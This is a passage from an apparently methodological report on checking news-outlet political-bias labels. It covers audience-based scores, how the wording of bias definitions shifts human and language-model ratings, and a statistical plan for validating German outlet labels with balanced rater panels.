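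Yang describes the agreement with MBFC and AllSides as high. It is good, but clearly weaker than the agreement among audience scores. Measures made in similar ways share strengths and mistakes, so they tend to agree more with each other than with measures made differently. The correlation of 0.77 is therefore more useful evidence for MBFC than a higher correlation with a similar rater would be. It covers nearly 3,000 outlets, and the Twitter users in the sample weren't trying to rate outlets.

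The two lowest correlations are harder to interpret. AllSides says its community votes aren't blind, because visitors can see the outlet, its current rating and how others voted. It also hasn't balanced the votes to represent the public. The sets of outlets also differ from row to row, which can change a correlation.

An audience's politics can differ from an outlet's. *DomainDemo* includes a local news site in Oklahoma City with a score of +0.297 and one in the Boston area with a score of −0.387. The Boston site would count as left-leaning in the AI search audit. But most of its score may reflect that Democrats are more common in Massachusetts, and its reports on school boards and road works may have no political leaning. *DomainDemo* also measures how local each website's audience is, so researchers can identify these sites and leave them out.

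A score of zero isn't neutral either. Yang and colleagues warn that the scores show only relative differences. Democrats in their sample shared an average of 74.9 different websites and Republicans 54.5, so a website that made up the same proportion of both parties' lists would score (54.5 − 74.9) ÷ (54.5 + 74.9), or about −0.16. By that standard, CNN's audience is very slightly right of the middle. Researchers who turn the scores into labels should choose their own midpoint, for example from outlets that several raters consider balanced.

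*DomainDemo* scores more than 129,000 websites, so it's a convenient check on American outlet labels. It's a poor check for other countries, because the American voters who link to a German newspaper aren't typical of its readers. It also gives every article from an outlet the same score.

### How the definition changes the labels

People can instead read the articles and label them, but their labels depend on what a researcher asks them to look for. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had 354 Americans each rate six news articles for four kinds of bias. Participants used a six-point scale to rate how much they agreed that an article contained each kind. For each kind, the researchers randomly assigned every participant one of three definitions from the academic literature.

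The definition mattered most for linguistic bias. Three groups rated the same set of 300 articles, each using a different definition. The average rating was 3.77 among participants who looked for loaded words, 3.40 among those who looked for grammar that hides responsibility, and 2.97 among those who looked for demeaning labels. Longer definitions with more examples made little difference.

Political bias was the most stable kind. Its three definitions were favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a side, selective coverage of issues, and the way an article interprets facts. Changing the definition moved the average by at most 0.19 points. People with the same definition also agreed best on political bias, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 for the other three kinds. (Krippendorff's alpha, explained below, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.)

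This is encouraging for anyone planning to have people label political articles, though 0.56 is still low. The ratings measured how much political bias an article contained, not its direction, so the results don't show how often a different definition would change a label from "left" to "center". Definitions tended to matter more for articles in the middle of the scale. If the same is true of direction, the choice of definition would mainly affect articles near the border between center and left or right.

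Wessel and colleagues gave the same definitions to four language models. Changing the definition shifted political bias ratings by at most 0.76 points for GPT-4o and 0.37 to 0.50 points for the other three, or two to four times the shift among people. A team that replaces human raters with a model therefore needs to be more careful about the definition. Agreement between models isn't a reliable check either, because GPT-4o's and Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings of the same articles correlated at 0.73 to 0.82, while the models' ratings correlated with people's at only 0.26 to 0.51.

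### A validation for German news

Germany is a good place for a full check on projected labels because the outlet ratings there have already passed a check. The plan below tests whether MBFC's ratings of German outlets describe the articles those outlets publish. It would work in any country with enough rated outlets.

MBFC lists 77 German outlets. The team picks 40, with as even a mix of left, center and right as the list allows, and draws ten articles at random from each outlet's output over several months. Sampling only the politics section would give a better result than a benchmark that uses whole websites would get.

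As with the multilingual test sets, the number of outlets matters more than the number of articles. Suppose that the projected label matches the readers' label for 80% of 400 articles. If the articles were independent, the margin of error would be about 4 points. But articles from one outlet tend to match or fail together. The intra-outlet correlation describes how strongly, from 0 (no more than articles from different outlets) to 1 (all match or all fail). To allow for it, multiply the margin by the square root of the design effect:

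design effect = 1 + (articles per outlet − 1) × intra-outlet correlation

With 20 articles from each of 20 outlets and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, and the margin grows from 3.9 points to about 10. The 400 articles provide about as much information as 60 independent ones. The table uses the same correlation throughout.

| Articles | Outlets | Articles per outlet | Margin of error |
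|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 1 | 3.9 points |
| 400 | 80 | 5 | 5.8 points |
| 400 | 40 | 10 | 7.5 points |
| 400 | 20 | 20 | 10.1 points |
| 2,000 | 20 | 100 | 9.7 points |

Collecting five times as many articles from the same 20 outlets barely reduces the margin of error, while doubling the number of outlets cuts it by a quarter without adding any reading. The 0.3 is an assumption, and the team should replace it with an estimate from its own data.

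Before anyone reads the articles, the team removes outlet names, bylines, logos and standard footers. Raters may still recognise a newspaper by its style, so they guess the outlet after labelling each article. The team can report results separately for articles whose outlet the rater guessed correctly. If the projected labels match the raters' labels much more often on those articles, the raters were probably using the outlet's reputation to judge them.

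Each article gets three German raters, one from each of three political camps. Ad Fontes Media, which balances its panels in the same way, gives its analysts 35 hours of initial training. A short training session with agreed examples is worth the time, although untrained raters would be cheaper. If each rater spends five minutes on an article, rating 400 articles takes 100 hours in total.

All the raters use one written definition of left and right in German politics, and they can choose left, center, right or "not political". On about 50 of the articles, extra raters from the same camps use a second definition, so the team can see how much the labels depend on the wording.

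The raters shouldn't discuss an article before all three have submitted their labels, because agreement calculated after a discussion would be too high.

Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the raters agree:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

It works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and it can penalize confusing left with right more than confusing left with center. For example, if left is −1, center is 0 and right is +1, disagreement can be measured as the squared distance between two labels.

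| Rater 1 | Rater 2, first case | Rater 2, second case |
|---|---|---|
| left | left | left |
| left | center | right |
| center | center | center |
| center | center | center |
| right | right | right |
| **Agreement** | 80% | 80% |
| **Alpha** | 0.82 | 0.40 |

In the first case, the average squared distance between the two raters' labels is 0.2. Across all possible pairs of the ten labels, it is 1.09, so alpha is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 1.09, or 0.82. In the second case, the raters disagree by the whole width of the scale, so the two averages are 0.8 and 1.33, and alpha falls to 0.40. "Not political" is not a point on this scale, so the team needs one alpha for whether an article is political and another for the leaning of political articles.

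Several raters together are more reliable than one. If r is the reliability of a single rater and k the number of raters, the reliability of their average is

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If one rater has a reliability of 0.56, the figure Wessel and colleagues found for political bias, three raters together have a reliability of 0.79 and six have 0.88. If the outlet ratings have a reliability of 0.8, moving from one rater to three raises the highest observable correlation from 0.67 to 0.80. Three more raters would add little, and the money would be better spent on more outlets.

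The team should also compare left-leaning raters with right-leaning ones. It is normal for raters on the left to place the average article further right than raters on the right do, and the balanced panel largely cancels this out. But if the two groups rank the articles in different orders, they don't share an idea of left and right, and averaging their labels would hide this.

The simplest way to judge the projected labels is to treat them as a fourth rater. The team calculates how often each pair of human raters agrees, then how often the projected label agrees with each of them. If the human raters agree with each other on 75% of articles and with the projected label on 72%, copying the outlet's rating is nearly as good as hiring another reader, but it wouldn't be if they agreed with the projected label on only 45%. The comparison is fair because it doesn't assume that the human labels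 are perfect.

An article that the raters call "not political" counts as a mismatch, since MBFC's scale has no such category for outlets. The team should report the result with and without these articles, because the difference shows how much a filter for political content would help. It should also report the result for each outlet and each label, since projected labels could work well for openly partisan outlets but badly for mainstream newspapers.

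The team can also test whether the labels predict which members of parliament link to the articles in the following weeks. Among articles from the same newspaper, those that readers placed on the left should get more links from left-wing members. This check would need a larger sample labelled by fewer raters, because there are only ten articles from each newspaper and politicians won't share many of them. Politicians also link to articles to attack them, so someone has to read the posts.

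Finally, the team should publish every rater's label and camp, instead of only the majority label. Other researchers can then apply their own rule for ties and disagreements, and use the 400 articles to test classifiers.
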